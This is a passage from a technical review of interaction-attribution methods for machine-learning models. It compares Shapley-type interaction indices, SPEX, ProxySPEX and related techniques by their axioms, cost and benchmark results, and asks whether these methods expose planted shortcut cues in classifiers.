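Five of the indices have uniqueness theorems, all of which assume linearity, symmetry and dummy. Under these three axioms, the Shapley interaction index is the only index that also satisfies recursion and gives single parts their Shapley values. The Banzhaf interaction index is the only one that satisfies recursion and gives single parts their Banzhaf values. Shapley-Taylor is the only one that satisfies efficiency and interaction distribution. Among faithful indices that satisfy the three axioms, only Faith-Shap is efficient, and only Faith-Banzhaf is 2-efficient when there are at least three parts. Bordt and von Luxburg construct n-Shapley values directly instead of deriving them from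 axioms.

Ren and colleagues prove that the plain dividend satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy, efficiency, recursion, interaction distribution and anonymity, which says that relabelling the parts makes no difference. It also fits every score exactly. It fails 2-efficiency, because "never" and "fails" have dividends of −1 each but the merged phrase has +1. Its practical drawback is that the list of dividends is long, and cutting it off at pairs doesn't work. For the triage model, that would leave only zeros and predict "not urgent" for the one patient the model classifies as urgent.

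### What a capped list can hide

All four capped indices give positive scores to pairs of symptoms, although no pair makes a case urgent. Three of them also give negative scores to single symptoms, although no symptom ever lowers the output. An auditor who read the Faith-Shap list literally might falsely report that fever lowers the model's output and that the model has a separate rule for fever with rash. The negative scores only offset the pair scores, which would otherwise add up to 1.5 when all three symptoms are present.

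The next table shows the output that each list predicts, found by adding the scores of all the visible symptoms and pairs.

| Symptoms visible | Actual output | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap and n-Shapley | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| one | 0 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/8 |
| two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

Over the eight masked versions, the squared errors add up to 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor, 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/8 for Faith-Banzhaf, which is the smallest total possible for a formula limited to single symptoms and pairs. Faith-Banzhaf predicts best, but its scores for harmless symptoms are also the most negative, so good prediction doesn't mean the individual scores can be read as reasons.

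Different models can also produce the same capped list. A second triage model that subtracted 1/6 for each symptom and added 1/2 for each pair, with no three-way rule, would have the same Faith-Shap and n-Shapley scores as the original. Bordt and von Luxburg make the general point that different functions can have the same n-Shapley values whenever the cap is below the number of parts.

The cap can even determine the sign of a score. If the model requires four symptoms instead of three, Faith-Shap gives the following values.

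| Cap | Each symptom | Each pair | Each set of three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – | – |
| 2 | −1/5 | 3/10 | – | – |
| 3 | 1/20 | −1/5 | 1/2 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two auditors could use the same model, masks and index and still disagree about whether fever and rash reinforce or weaken each other, if one capped interactions at two inputs and the other at three. Tsai and colleagues consider it an advantage that their index adapts to the cap, and it is one for approximating the model's output. But an auditor who wants to know the model's reasons can't interpret a score without knowing the cap.

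These problems don't arise if the model has no interactions above the cap. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) calls a function k-additive if its dividends are all zero above order k. For such functions, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all return the plain dividends. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* confirms this for a model with two inputs and a cap of two. If an auditor computes these indices exactly and they disagree, the model must have interactions above the cap. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, since Faith-Shap and n-Shapley agree on the three-symptom rule and are both misleading about it.

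How often this matters depends on the model. In Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments on tabular data, the typical order of the interactions varied a lot between classifiers. A random forest that predicted income relied on very high orders, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by its most similar past cases. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier is still easy to explain by showing those past cases. A model with high-order interactions is hard to describe using small sets of inputs, but it may still have a simple explanation of another kind.

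When a finding depends on only a few parts, an auditor can often avoid the problem by computing all their dividends. Masking three symptoms in every combination gives eight versions of the input, and the scores for those eight are enough to tell the three-way rule from a set of pairwise rules. The result still holds only for one fixed background.

### The dispute over the top order

Shapley-Taylor divides the dividend of any set larger than the cap entirely among its subsets of the capped size. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose this so that the score of a set smaller than the cap would reflect only an interaction of that set's size. They accept that scores at the cap also include larger interactions, and note that raising the cap reduces this problem but lengthens the explanation.

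"The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index" mainly criticizes the Shapley interaction index for producing inflated totals. For an AND rule of n parts, the pair scores alone add up to n/2, so the inflation grows with the size of the rule. The paper's second example is a model that adds 1 for each of three parts and an extra c when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each part 1 and each pair c/3, which the paper presents as the expected result. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. Subtracting half of the pair scores from a part's Shapley value corrects the total, but leaves the part with 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) When c is above 6, a part that adds 1 therefore gets a negative score. The same objection applies to n-Shapley with a cap of two, which is identical to this corrected index, and to Faith-Shap, which gives the same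 values here.

Tsai and colleagues reply that Shapley-Taylor gives too little credit to the lower orders and makes the top-order scores unreliable. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for each pair, because any two people may fail to cooperate. When interactions are capped at two people, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody produces anything alone, and each pair +0.1, even though each extra pair lowers output. If the loss per pair is 0.2, the full group produces nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, even though smaller groups are productive.

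Dhamdhere and colleagues' majority-vote example is also a problem for their own index, Shapley-Taylor. Their function outputs 1 when at least half of its parts are present, which for three parts means two or more. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, which they find implausible for a function that depends on pairs. Shapley-Taylor gives each part 0 and each pair 1/3. But it gives the same scores to the triage rule, which requires all three symptoms, so an auditor who saw only these scores couldn't tell whether two symptoms are enough.

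Faith-Shap does distinguish the two functions. It assigns the majority vote 1/3 for each part and 0 for each pair, so it represents the vote as a simple count with no interaction. This approximation is reasonable, but it omits the threshold, which an auditor of a triage model would want to know.

The indices differ partly in how they weight contexts, meaning which other parts of the input are visible. At the top order, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both average a set's joint effect over x, the probability that each other part is visible. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to low values of x, with an average of 1/3 when interactions are capped at order two, while Faith-Shap's weights are centred on one half. Plain dividends correspond to x = 0, where every other part is masked. Heavily masked inputs are usually the least like a network's training data, which counts somewhat against Shapley-Taylor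 and more against reading low-order dividends on their own.

On the other hand, if the cap is at least two, Shapley-Taylor never gives a negative score to a single part that never lowers the output, because it scores the part by its effect when no other part is present. Thies and colleagues list monotonicity, which rules out such negative scores, among the axioms of the family that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. Faith-Shap violates monotonicity in the triage example.

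The examples on each side mostly test the other side's index against a goal it wasn't designed for. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) concludes that emphasizing the top order can be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on the purpose. An auditor who wants to predict the output on masked inputs has good reason to prefer Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. For reading individual effects, Shapley-Taylor is safer below the cap, where its scores are exact dividends. Its top-order scores are better treated as a remainder than as findings.

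### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Integrated Hessians works with slopes instead of masks. It builds on Integrated Gradients, the first-order method that follows a path from the baseline to the input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply that method to its own result, to measure how much one part contributes to another part's score. For two parts i and j, with input x and baseline x′, the formula is

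Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at x′ + αβ(x − x′) dα dβ,

with α and β running from 0 to 1. The pair's full score is twice this, because each part affects the other's score. In one of their examples, a language model, DistilBERT, called "this movie was not bad" positive, while a simpler convolutional network called it negative. Only DistilBERT showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", which helps to explain why the two disagreed. If the triage model multiplied three numbers between 0 and 1, the method would give 1/9 to each symptom and 2/9 to each pair. But two models with the same output on all eight masked versions can get different scores, since the method also depends on what happens when a symptom is half present. This can be useful: for the function x^100 · y, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that the Shapley value credits both inputs equally, while Integrated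 Gradients gives 100/101 of the credit to x. They also show that Integrated Hessians gives some of a pure two-part interaction to the single parts, and they propose a correction. The method needs access to the network's gradients, and it needs adapting for networks built from ReLU units, whose second derivatives are zero.

Archipelago, introduced in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, separates finding an interaction from scoring it. It measures the joint effect of each pair twice, once with all other parts visible and once with all of them masked, and averages the squares. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups and scores each group as v(group) − v(nothing). In the triage example, every pair has a strength of 1/2, so the method correctly merges all three symptoms into one group with a score of 1. The majority vote would give the same result, so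 the auditor learns which symptoms belong together but not how many are needed. Tsang and colleagues argue that a dividend is a poor measure of what a phrase contributes. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the words "bad" and "awful" can have a positive interaction because the second adds little to the first, yet together they are clearly negative. Janizek and colleagues answer that Archipelago's score measures a group's total contribution, not an interaction, so the two aren't comparable. Both quantities are useful. The phrase "never fails" adds +1 to the film's score, and its interaction of +3 shows that the words mean something different together. Archipelago can miss interactions that appear only when some of the other parts are visible and others are masked. If many pairs overlap, it can also merge most of the input into one group, so a readable result may require a threshold.

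### What the axioms can justify

Axioms can rule out bad formulas. Without dummy, an index could assign influence to an input that the model ignores, and without efficiency, the scores need not add up to a fixed total. The shared axioms also limit the possible formulas. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that every index with linearity, symmetry and dummy is a weighted sum of the joint effects Δ(S | T), with weights that depend only on the sizes of S and T. If the index must also be a best fit with finite weights, Tsai and colleagues prove that only two numbers remain free.

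The final choice depends on a further axiom, and the arguments about it are mostly about taste. Tsai and colleagues call recursion and interaction distribution less natural than the original Shapley axioms, but their best-fit requirement is natural mainly to someone who wants to predict masked scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn translate many of the axioms into rules for sharing out dividends, which makes the choice clearer. Interaction distribution, for instance, sends oversized dividends to the top order. They note that no method satisfies every axiom in the literature, and they urge researchers to settle on a goal before choosing a method.

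If the list has no cap, choosing one index over another adds no information, because an auditor can convert a full list of Shapley or Banzhaf interaction scores into dividends and back without losing anything. A cap discards information, and how it does so depends on the index.

Axioms also can't show that an interaction corresponds to anything in the network, since all the formulas work just as well on random numbers. If a company tells an auditor that it used the only index with certain properties, it has explained its choice of formula, but it still has to show that the pairs on its list change the model's decisions on real patients.

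## Can interactions be found in long inputs, and which method predicts the model best?

Exact dividends take one call to the model for each masked version of the input, and for an input with a thousand parts, the number of versions has 302 digits. Capping the order shortens the list of interactions but still leaves too many. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs, about 166 million sets of three and about 8 trillion sets of five. For an input with n parts, the number of sets with up to d parts grows roughly as n^d, so a method that scores each set separately soon runs out of time or memory, even if it makes few calls to the model.

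### Estimating interactions from random masks

The older method estimates Shapley interactions by drawing random orders of the parts and measuring joint effects along each order. Fumagalli and colleagues note that each update of the scores then takes many model calls. Their method, SHAP-IQ, rewrites an index as a weighted sum over all masked versions of the input. Each version's weight depends only on how many parts are visible and how many of those belong to the set being scored, so a single call can update the score of every set.

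An auditor can estimate the Banzhaf interaction of a pair by drawing random versions of the input in which each part is visible with probability one half. For each version, the auditor records +4v if both members of the pair are visible or both are hidden, and −4v if only one is visible. The average of these records estimates the interaction. For the four versions of "never fails", the records are 0, 4, 4 and 4, and their average is 3, which is the exact interaction.

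SHAP-IQ is unbiased, but its error starts large, and halving it takes four times as many calls. Thies and colleagues prove that, for one common way of drawing the masks, the worst-case variance for Shapley interactions of two or more parts grows as n^(s−1), where n is the number of parts in the input and s is the order of the interaction. Going from ten parts to a thousand multiplies this variance by about 100 for pairs and 10,000 for sets of three. Their worst case is a model that always outputs 1. All of its interactions are zero, but the estimates still vary because they are built from the raw scores. Fumagalli and colleagues first subtract v(nothing) from every score, which fixes this example but not the general problem.

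Later methods reduce the scatter. KernelSHAP-IQ fits all the interactions together by weighted regression, and SVARM-IQ sorts the masks into groups before averaging. Both still keep a score for every candidate set. When Kang and colleagues published SPEX in 2025, the standard benchmark for such methods had no inputs with more than 20 parts.

### How SPEX finds interactions without listing them

SPEX assumes that a few parity terms account for most of the score. Each term covers a set of parts of the input, and its weight is added when an even number of those parts are masked and subtracted otherwise. The scores of "never fails" correspond to a constant of −0.25, a weight of +0.25 for each word and a weight of +0.75 for the pair. If only "never" is visible, for example, the sum is −0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.75 = −1. For an input with n parts, SPEX has to find the few large weights among 2^n possible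 ones. For a review of 1,000 words, the procedure works as follows.

1. **Sort the terms into bins.** Wire each word to a random selection of eight on/off switches, and make the word visible when an odd number of its switches are on. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores produces 256 totals, called bins. Each parity term contributes to exactly one bin, which depends on the wiring of its words. If the model has 100 strong terms, about 68 of them will be the only strong term in their bin.
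2. **Flip some words.** Choose a set of words and reverse their state in all 256 masks, so that visible words become hidden and hidden words become visible. A term's contribution changes sign if the term contains an odd number of the flipped words. Otherwise it stays the same.
3. **Identify the term from its signs.** If every term had just one word, ten flips would be enough. Number the words in binary, and let each flip cover all the words with a 1 in a given digit. The sign changes then spell out the word's number. Terms with several words need more flips, which SPEX takes from a BCH code, an error-correcting code designed for noisy communication channels. At the paper's setting, t = 5, the basic decoder identifies a term if its number of words plus the number of misread signs is at most five. A three-word term can therefore survive two misread signs.
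4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX uses three different random wirings. When it identifies a term in one of them, it subtracts that term from the matching bins in the other two, which may leave another term alone in its bin. This exchange, called message passing, continues until it finds no new terms. Of 100 strong terms, only about three would start out sharing a bin with another strong term in all three wirings.

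The number of calls is about C · 2^b · t · log₂ n, where C is the number of wirings and b the number of switches. With C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 1,000, this gives about 38,300. Kang and colleagues used 43,008 calls (3 × 256 × 56) at this length, because the code needs 55 flips and each wiring also has a round without flips. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

SPEX needs too many model calls to be worth using on short inputs. Its budget for inputs of 12 to 36 parts is 21,504 calls, but an input with 14 parts has only 16,384 masked versions. For inputs of 14 parts or fewer, an auditor should run every masked version instead.

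### Why parities handle noise better than AND rules

In this search, noise is everything that the few strong terms leave out, including thousands of weak interactions. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a five-part dividend has an error of about 0.57 because it combines 32 scores. Running the model on other masked versions doesn't reduce that error. A parity weight is a signed average over all masked versions, so with ten parts its error is 0.1/√1,024, or about 0.003, no matter how many parts the term includes.

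That comparison overstates the parities' advantage, because an AND rule of five parts with a weight of 1 gives the five-part parity a weight of only 1/32. Relative to the size of the signal, the parity estimate is still 5.7 times as accurate as the dividend estimate.

Parities are also orthonormal, so the squared errors in all their weights add up to the average squared error in the predictions. If an explanation has an R² of 0.71, the squared errors in its weights, including the weights of terms it misses, add up to 29% of the variance in the scores. Kang and colleagues note that AND rules are easy to compute from a finished SPEX fit. But the conversion magnifies high-order terms and their errors, so a good R² is little reason to trust the high-order AND rules.

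### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy it exploits

Tens of thousands of calls to a large model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of them with calls to a stand-in that takes much less. It runs the language model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's scores. These are hundreds of small decision trees added together, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. *ProxySPEX* then computes the parity weights of the trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 weights predicted the scores as well as the full set did. A final regression on the original scores can refine the weights it keeps.

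This works well if strong interactions are hierarchical, meaning that subsets of a strong set are also strong. To measure this, Butler and colleagues took the strongest parity terms for an input, removed one part from each term in every possible way, and counted how many of the resulting smaller terms were also on the list. More than 80% were, for both film reviews and image captions. They used 20 samples and ran SPEX on them until its R² exceeded 0.9, so the evidence comes only from fits that were already good.

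A high hierarchy score doesn't mean that the model builds its three-part rules out of two-part ones. Written in parities, any AND rule becomes a set of equal-sized terms, one for each subset of its inputs. The triage model has a single AND rule, for three symptoms together, which becomes eight such terms. The model therefore scores 100% for hierarchy without having any rule for a pair.

It does help explain why the trees succeed. Each symptom changes the triage model's average output by itself, so a tree can find a useful first split. In a pure parity, no single part changes the average, so a tree that grows one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first one. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten random five-part parities and no smaller terms.

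Long AND rules cause a different problem. Random masks hide each part of the input half the time, so all the words in a ten-word rule are visible in only one mask out of 1,024 on average. In 5,000 calls, the auditor would see the rule apply about five times.

### Prediction on fresh masks

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with the main alternatives by measuring R² on 10,000 random test masks for each input. They used three tasks:

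- 160 film reviews, divided into words, with a DistilBERT classifier;
- 100 questions from DROP, which requires counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, divided into words;
- 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, divided into sentences.

A Llama model with 3 billion weights answered the questions. LIME's simple model is a weighted sum with one weight per part. The table shows selected results. For the three capped indices, it gives the best result among the orders Kang and colleagues could run, with the order in brackets.

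| Input | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 (4) | 0.92 (4) | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.98 (3) | 0.95 (3) | 0.46 (2) | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 (2) | 0.82 (2) | −0.30 (2) | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | – | – | 0.59 | −17.31 |
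| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 (2) | 0.17 (2) | – | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.84 (4) | 0.73 (4) | – | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.72 (3) | 0.40 (3) | – | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 (2) | 0.32 (2) | – | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | – | – | 0.53 | −0.31 |

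Up to about 60 parts, Faith-Banzhaf predicts the model about as well as SPEX, and sometimes slightly better. The groups are small (20 reviews each, for instance), so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. Faith-Banzhaf becomes impractical on longer inputs because it has to fit too many weights. At order three, it needs about 5,000 for 31 parts and about 170 million for 1,000. The perfect scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because the training budget was large enough to cover most or all masked versions of such short reviews.

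The test suits some methods better than others. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally, as the test does, while Faith-Shap gives more weight to nearly full and nearly empty inputs, which rarely occur among random masks. SHAP isn't designed to predict masked scores, so its score of −17.31 exaggerates SPEX's advantage, and LIME is the fairer first-order comparison. Shapley-Taylor's results probably include a lot of sampling error. At order three it scored −710.85 on reviews of 16 to 31 words, and it didn't finish within half an hour on the two question-answering tasks.

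LIME fits no interactions, so its column also helps show how much of a high R² comes from them. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, its single-word weights already reach 0.83, so interactions can add at most 0.17. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, interactions raise R² from 0.38 to 0.87, which makes sense for questions that require combining sentences. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, LIME does nearly as well as SPEX, but both miss more than half of the variance.

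SPEX also found fewer terms as the reviews got longer, from an average of 370 for the shortest group to 82 for the longest. The number of bins stayed the same while R² fell, so SPEX probably missed many weaker terms in the longer reviews. The drop therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses fewer interactions on them.

Butler and colleagues then compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, a first-order fit similar to LIME. They gave every method the same budget of α · n · log₂ n calls, with α between 2 and 8, and tested on 1,000 masks per input. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and its lead grew with the budget. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. An auditor who can make only a few thousand calls may therefore do better with a first-order fit than with SPEX.

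ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness on film reviews and image captions. Training the trees is slow, so the whole analysis ran only about three times as fast with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP, the larger of the two models.

All these R² figures were measured on heavily masked inputs. When each of 1,000 words has an even chance of being masked, nearly every test mask hides between 450 and 550 of them. An explanation could predict the model's output well on such inputs and still be wrong about what happens when someone deletes one sentence from the original.

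### Removing the most important parts

The removal test stays closer to the original input. Each method predicts which r parts will change the output most when masked, and the researchers mask those parts and measure the actual change. When an explanation includes interactions, the effect of masking one part depends on which others are masked, so picking the parts with the highest scores may not produce the largest change. Butler and colleagues turn the choice into an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which is quick to solve when the explanation has few terms.

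In Kang and colleagues' version of the test, SPEX roughly matched the second-order indices on reviews of 32 to 63 words and beat every alternative on DROP and HotpotQA inputs of that length. On longer inputs, it beat all the first-order methods. Its advantage shrank with fewer calls to the model. With 8n · log₂ n calls, SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews, while ProxySPEX found parts with clearly more influence than those LASSO found. For a 64-sentence HotpotQA question, that is 3,072 calls, compared with the 27,648 Kang and colleagues used at that length.

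A large change confirms that the chosen parts matter together, but not that the interactions used to choose them are correct, since two explanations with quite different interactions can select the same words. The test also counts a change in either direction, so it doesn't check whether the explanation has the right sign.

### Recovering the sentences that people marked

In HotpotQA, people have labeled the sentences needed to answer each question, at most three per question. Kang and colleagues measured what share of the sentences in each method's ten strongest interactions had these labels. SPEX did better than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of model calls, and it came close to its best result with relatively few. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labeled sentences. The other third-order methods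 could not run at that length.

This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to know which passages a model combined. But a list can score well by leaving out irrelevant sentences, even if it also misses relevant ones. For example, an interaction consisting of one marked sentence gets full credit even if answering the question requires three.

Human labels also mark the evidence a person would need, which may differ from what the model used. The articles come from Wikipedia, so a model might have learned an answer in training and barely use the marked sentences. An accurate explanation of that model would get a poor recovery score.

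### Newer methods

Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP in May 2026. Like ProxySPEX, it trains boosted trees on the masked scores, but it computes interactions from the trees with a faster exact formula. It can also correct the trees' mistakes by using SHAP-IQ's sampling method to estimate the interactions in the difference between the real model and the trees. Adding these to the trees' interactions gives an estimate of the real model's interactions.

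The correction helps only when there are many calls relative to the number of parts. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of calls is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions up to order k. With n = 1,000 parts, that means far more than a thousand calls for pairs and far more than a million for sets of three. An auditor of a long prompt would therefore usually have to leave the trees' bias uncorrected.

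ProxySHAP was tested on 54 datasets, usually with 30 inputs each, and the largest inputs had 1,776 parts. Where possible, its estimates were compared with the true interaction values, which is a stricter test than predicting the model's scores on masked inputs. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ, often by several orders of magnitude.

Those results don't settle the question for long texts. All the real-world tables with more than 25 columns were paired with boosted-tree models, which gives a tree-based stand-in an advantage. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method also did well on neural networks. But the only text dataset in the benchmark was film reviews with 14 parts each, few enough for an auditor to compute every interaction exactly. No one can compute the true interactions of a language model on a 1,000-word prompt,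 so the only evidence at that length comes from prediction and removal tests.

The test closest to a long prompt used CLIP on 200 image-caption pairs, each with about 60 to 72 parts. Given the same time or number of model calls, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and the regression method designed for that task. Its correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result.

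For inputs with many parts, tuning the trees tended to lead to about 2,000 trees of depth three instead of the default 100 trees of depth six. A tree of depth three can't represent an interaction of more than three parts. The tuned version was more accurate, so an auditor looking for larger interactions may have to accept lower average accuracy to represent them.

Modelling interactions can help even someone who wants only first-order scores. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression that SHAP uses, then converts the result back to Shapley values. This makes the estimates more accurate for the same number of model calls.

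### What one long prompt costs

A prompt of 1,000 words has roughly 1,300 tokens, so the 43,008 calls of a SPEX analysis would process about 56 million tokens. This would cost about $56 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, or $560 at $10. If ProxySPEX's tenfold saving holds for the model and prompt being analyzed, about 4,300 calls would be enough. However, its main tests used larger budgets, and their formula gives about 20,000 to 80,000 calls for a prompt of this length.

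Running time depends mostly on hardware and software. In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, Butler and colleagues ran 120 multiple-choice questions in about 1.7 seconds on one H100 processor. At that rate, 43,008 calls would take ten minutes, although longer prompts would slow this down. The study of legal language models used an older processor, and at its speed the same number of calls would take 3 to 10 hours.

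A reasoning model is far more expensive to analyze because it writes out intermediate steps before answering. If it produces 5,000 tokens per call, a SPEX analysis generates 215 million. Its answer may also vary between runs on the same masked prompt, so the auditor may need several runs per mask to get a stable score. An auditor with only a chat window can't see the probabilities that Kang and colleagues use to score free-text answers.

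These figures are for one analysis, with one baseline value and one prompt layout. Repeating the analysis with two other kinds of masking triples the figures. Even then, the auditor has explained only one output, and 1,000 words is short compared with the documents people now give to language models.

Dividing the input into larger parts reduces the number of model runs needed. In their study of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation is exponential in the worst case and suggest using units larger than tokens, or only a few important parts. An auditor could divide a long prompt into 12 sections, run the model on all 4,096 masked versions, and then split the sections that matter into sentences. This can miss two sentences in the same section whose effects cancel out, because the section as a whole will seem to have no effect.

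Whatever the method, the auditor should set aside a few hundred masks for testing, including many that hide only one to five parts of the prompt. The baseline is a first-order fit on the same training masks. If the interactions don't improve on this baseline for the lightly edited prompts, they haven't helped to predict how the model responds to the kind of change a user is likely to make.

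## Do interactions expose shortcuts that single-input scores miss?

Some shortcuts rest on one cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, while others depend on a combination of cues. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, point to BERT classifiers that learned to largely ignore the text of a film review when it contained a rating like "3 out of 10". The "3" means nothing by itself, so interactions seem well suited to exposing this shortcut.

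A small example shows what first-order scores miss. Suppose the original X-ray shows two marks, a hospital tag and a border left by the scanner, and a classifier outputs 1 ("ill") or 0 depending only on those marks.

| The classifier outputs 1 if it sees | Drop in score when only the tag is masked | Shapley value of the tag | Shapley value of the border | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
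| the tag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| both marks | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| either mark | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| exactly one mark | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the first row, the Shapley values are all the auditor needs. In the second and third, they identify both marks but can't show how the marks combine. That matters to a hospital that wants to fix the problem by cropping out the tag, because cropping stops the "both" rule from working but not the "either" rule.

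The Shapley values miss the shortcut completely only in the last row. The rule in that row could arise if the hospital with the most ill patients prints one mark and the other hospitals print both or neither. Even then, masking one mark at a time reveals the shortcut. So first-order scores usually find the cues in a combined shortcut, at least when the auditor can compute the scores exactly, but they don't show the rule that combines the cues.

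### Planted words and planted coughs

Bastings and colleagues tested how well first-order methods find the cues in real networks. They added made-up tokens to three text datasets, in extra examples whose labels depended only on those tokens. The shortcut took one of three forms:

- a single token that gives away the label;
- a token that gives away the label only if a second special token is also present;
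- a pair of tokens whose order determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted single shortcut tokens into ordinary examples, so that neither token was informative alone. Networks trained on this data scored at least 99.7% on texts where only the shortcut could help, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers therefore knew which tokens mattered. They measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, counting the top token for the first form and the top two for the others.

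The table gives some of the results for BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network. The first three columns of figures are for short film reviews, and the last is for long ones.

| Method and network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair | Token in context, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Gradient size, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
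| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| LIME with 3,000 masks, BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LIME with 3,000 masks, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each token, finds both shortcut tokens almost every time in BERT. A first-order method can therefore find a shortcut that needs two words. With the LSTM, the same method typically finds one token and misses the other. On a dataset of toxic comments, a reader would have to go 26 tokens down the method's list, on average, to find both tokens of the token-in-context shortcut.

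An auditor can't rely on the best row of this table, because which method works depends on the network, and a perfect score on single tokens didn't predict success on pairs. The figures also come from one training run per network.

Interactions might help an auditor who has found only one of the two tokens. They would also show that the tokens work together, which a ranking can't. They wouldn't show that the order matters, because masking never swaps tokens. To test that, the auditor would have to swap the two tokens and rerun the network.

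An auditor has less reason to compute interactions when the shortcut is a single cue. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a speech-emotion dataset corrupted with coughs. A first-order explanation of a network trained on this dataset located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, which means that it ranked a random moment of coughing above a random other moment about 92% of the time. But in the example shown, the cough also got some importance in a network trained on the clean recordings, probably because those recordings contained very few coughs. An explanation may therefore highlight a cue because it is unfamiliar to the network, even if the network hasn't learned it as a shortcut.

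### Blue birds on red backgrounds

Li and Zhang planted a colour shortcut to show when networks stop learning complex interactions. The task was to tell photographs of birds from crops of the background around them. In the altered version, every bird was blue and every background was red. They trained three standard image networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-13) on each version and calculated

κ = strength of salient interactions among more than two patches / strength of all salient interactions,

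averaged over images. This share was usually low in the networks trained on the recoloured images. Li and Zhang conclude that these networks had collapsed into a simple model that didn't encode interactions between patches.

An auditor who has both networks could reasonably infer that the second one found an easier way to classify the images. They couldn't infer that it relied on colour, because the analysis measures interactions between patches, not colours. Both a list of interactions and a first-order heat map would show that patches of the bird raise the score for "bird", as they should in a good network. Recolouring a few test images would expose the reliance on colour much faster.

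The measure also has no fixed meaning without the clean network for comparison. Since κ is a share, it can fall even if no interaction disappears. For example, if interactions among more than two patches stay at a total strength of 10 while everything else rises from 10 to 90, κ drops from 50% to 10%.

Some colour shortcuts would even raise κ. Suppose a network outputs "bird" whenever any of ten patches is blue. As an OR rule, this is one interaction among ten patches, so κ is 100%. Written with AND rules alone, it becomes 1,023 equally strong terms, 968 of which involve more than two patches, so κ is 95%. A network that adds a little to the score for each blue patch also relies only on colour, but its κ is zero. A high κ could also come from a hospital tag whose letters spread over several patches, and a low one from a simple but valid rule.

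### What the legal study measured

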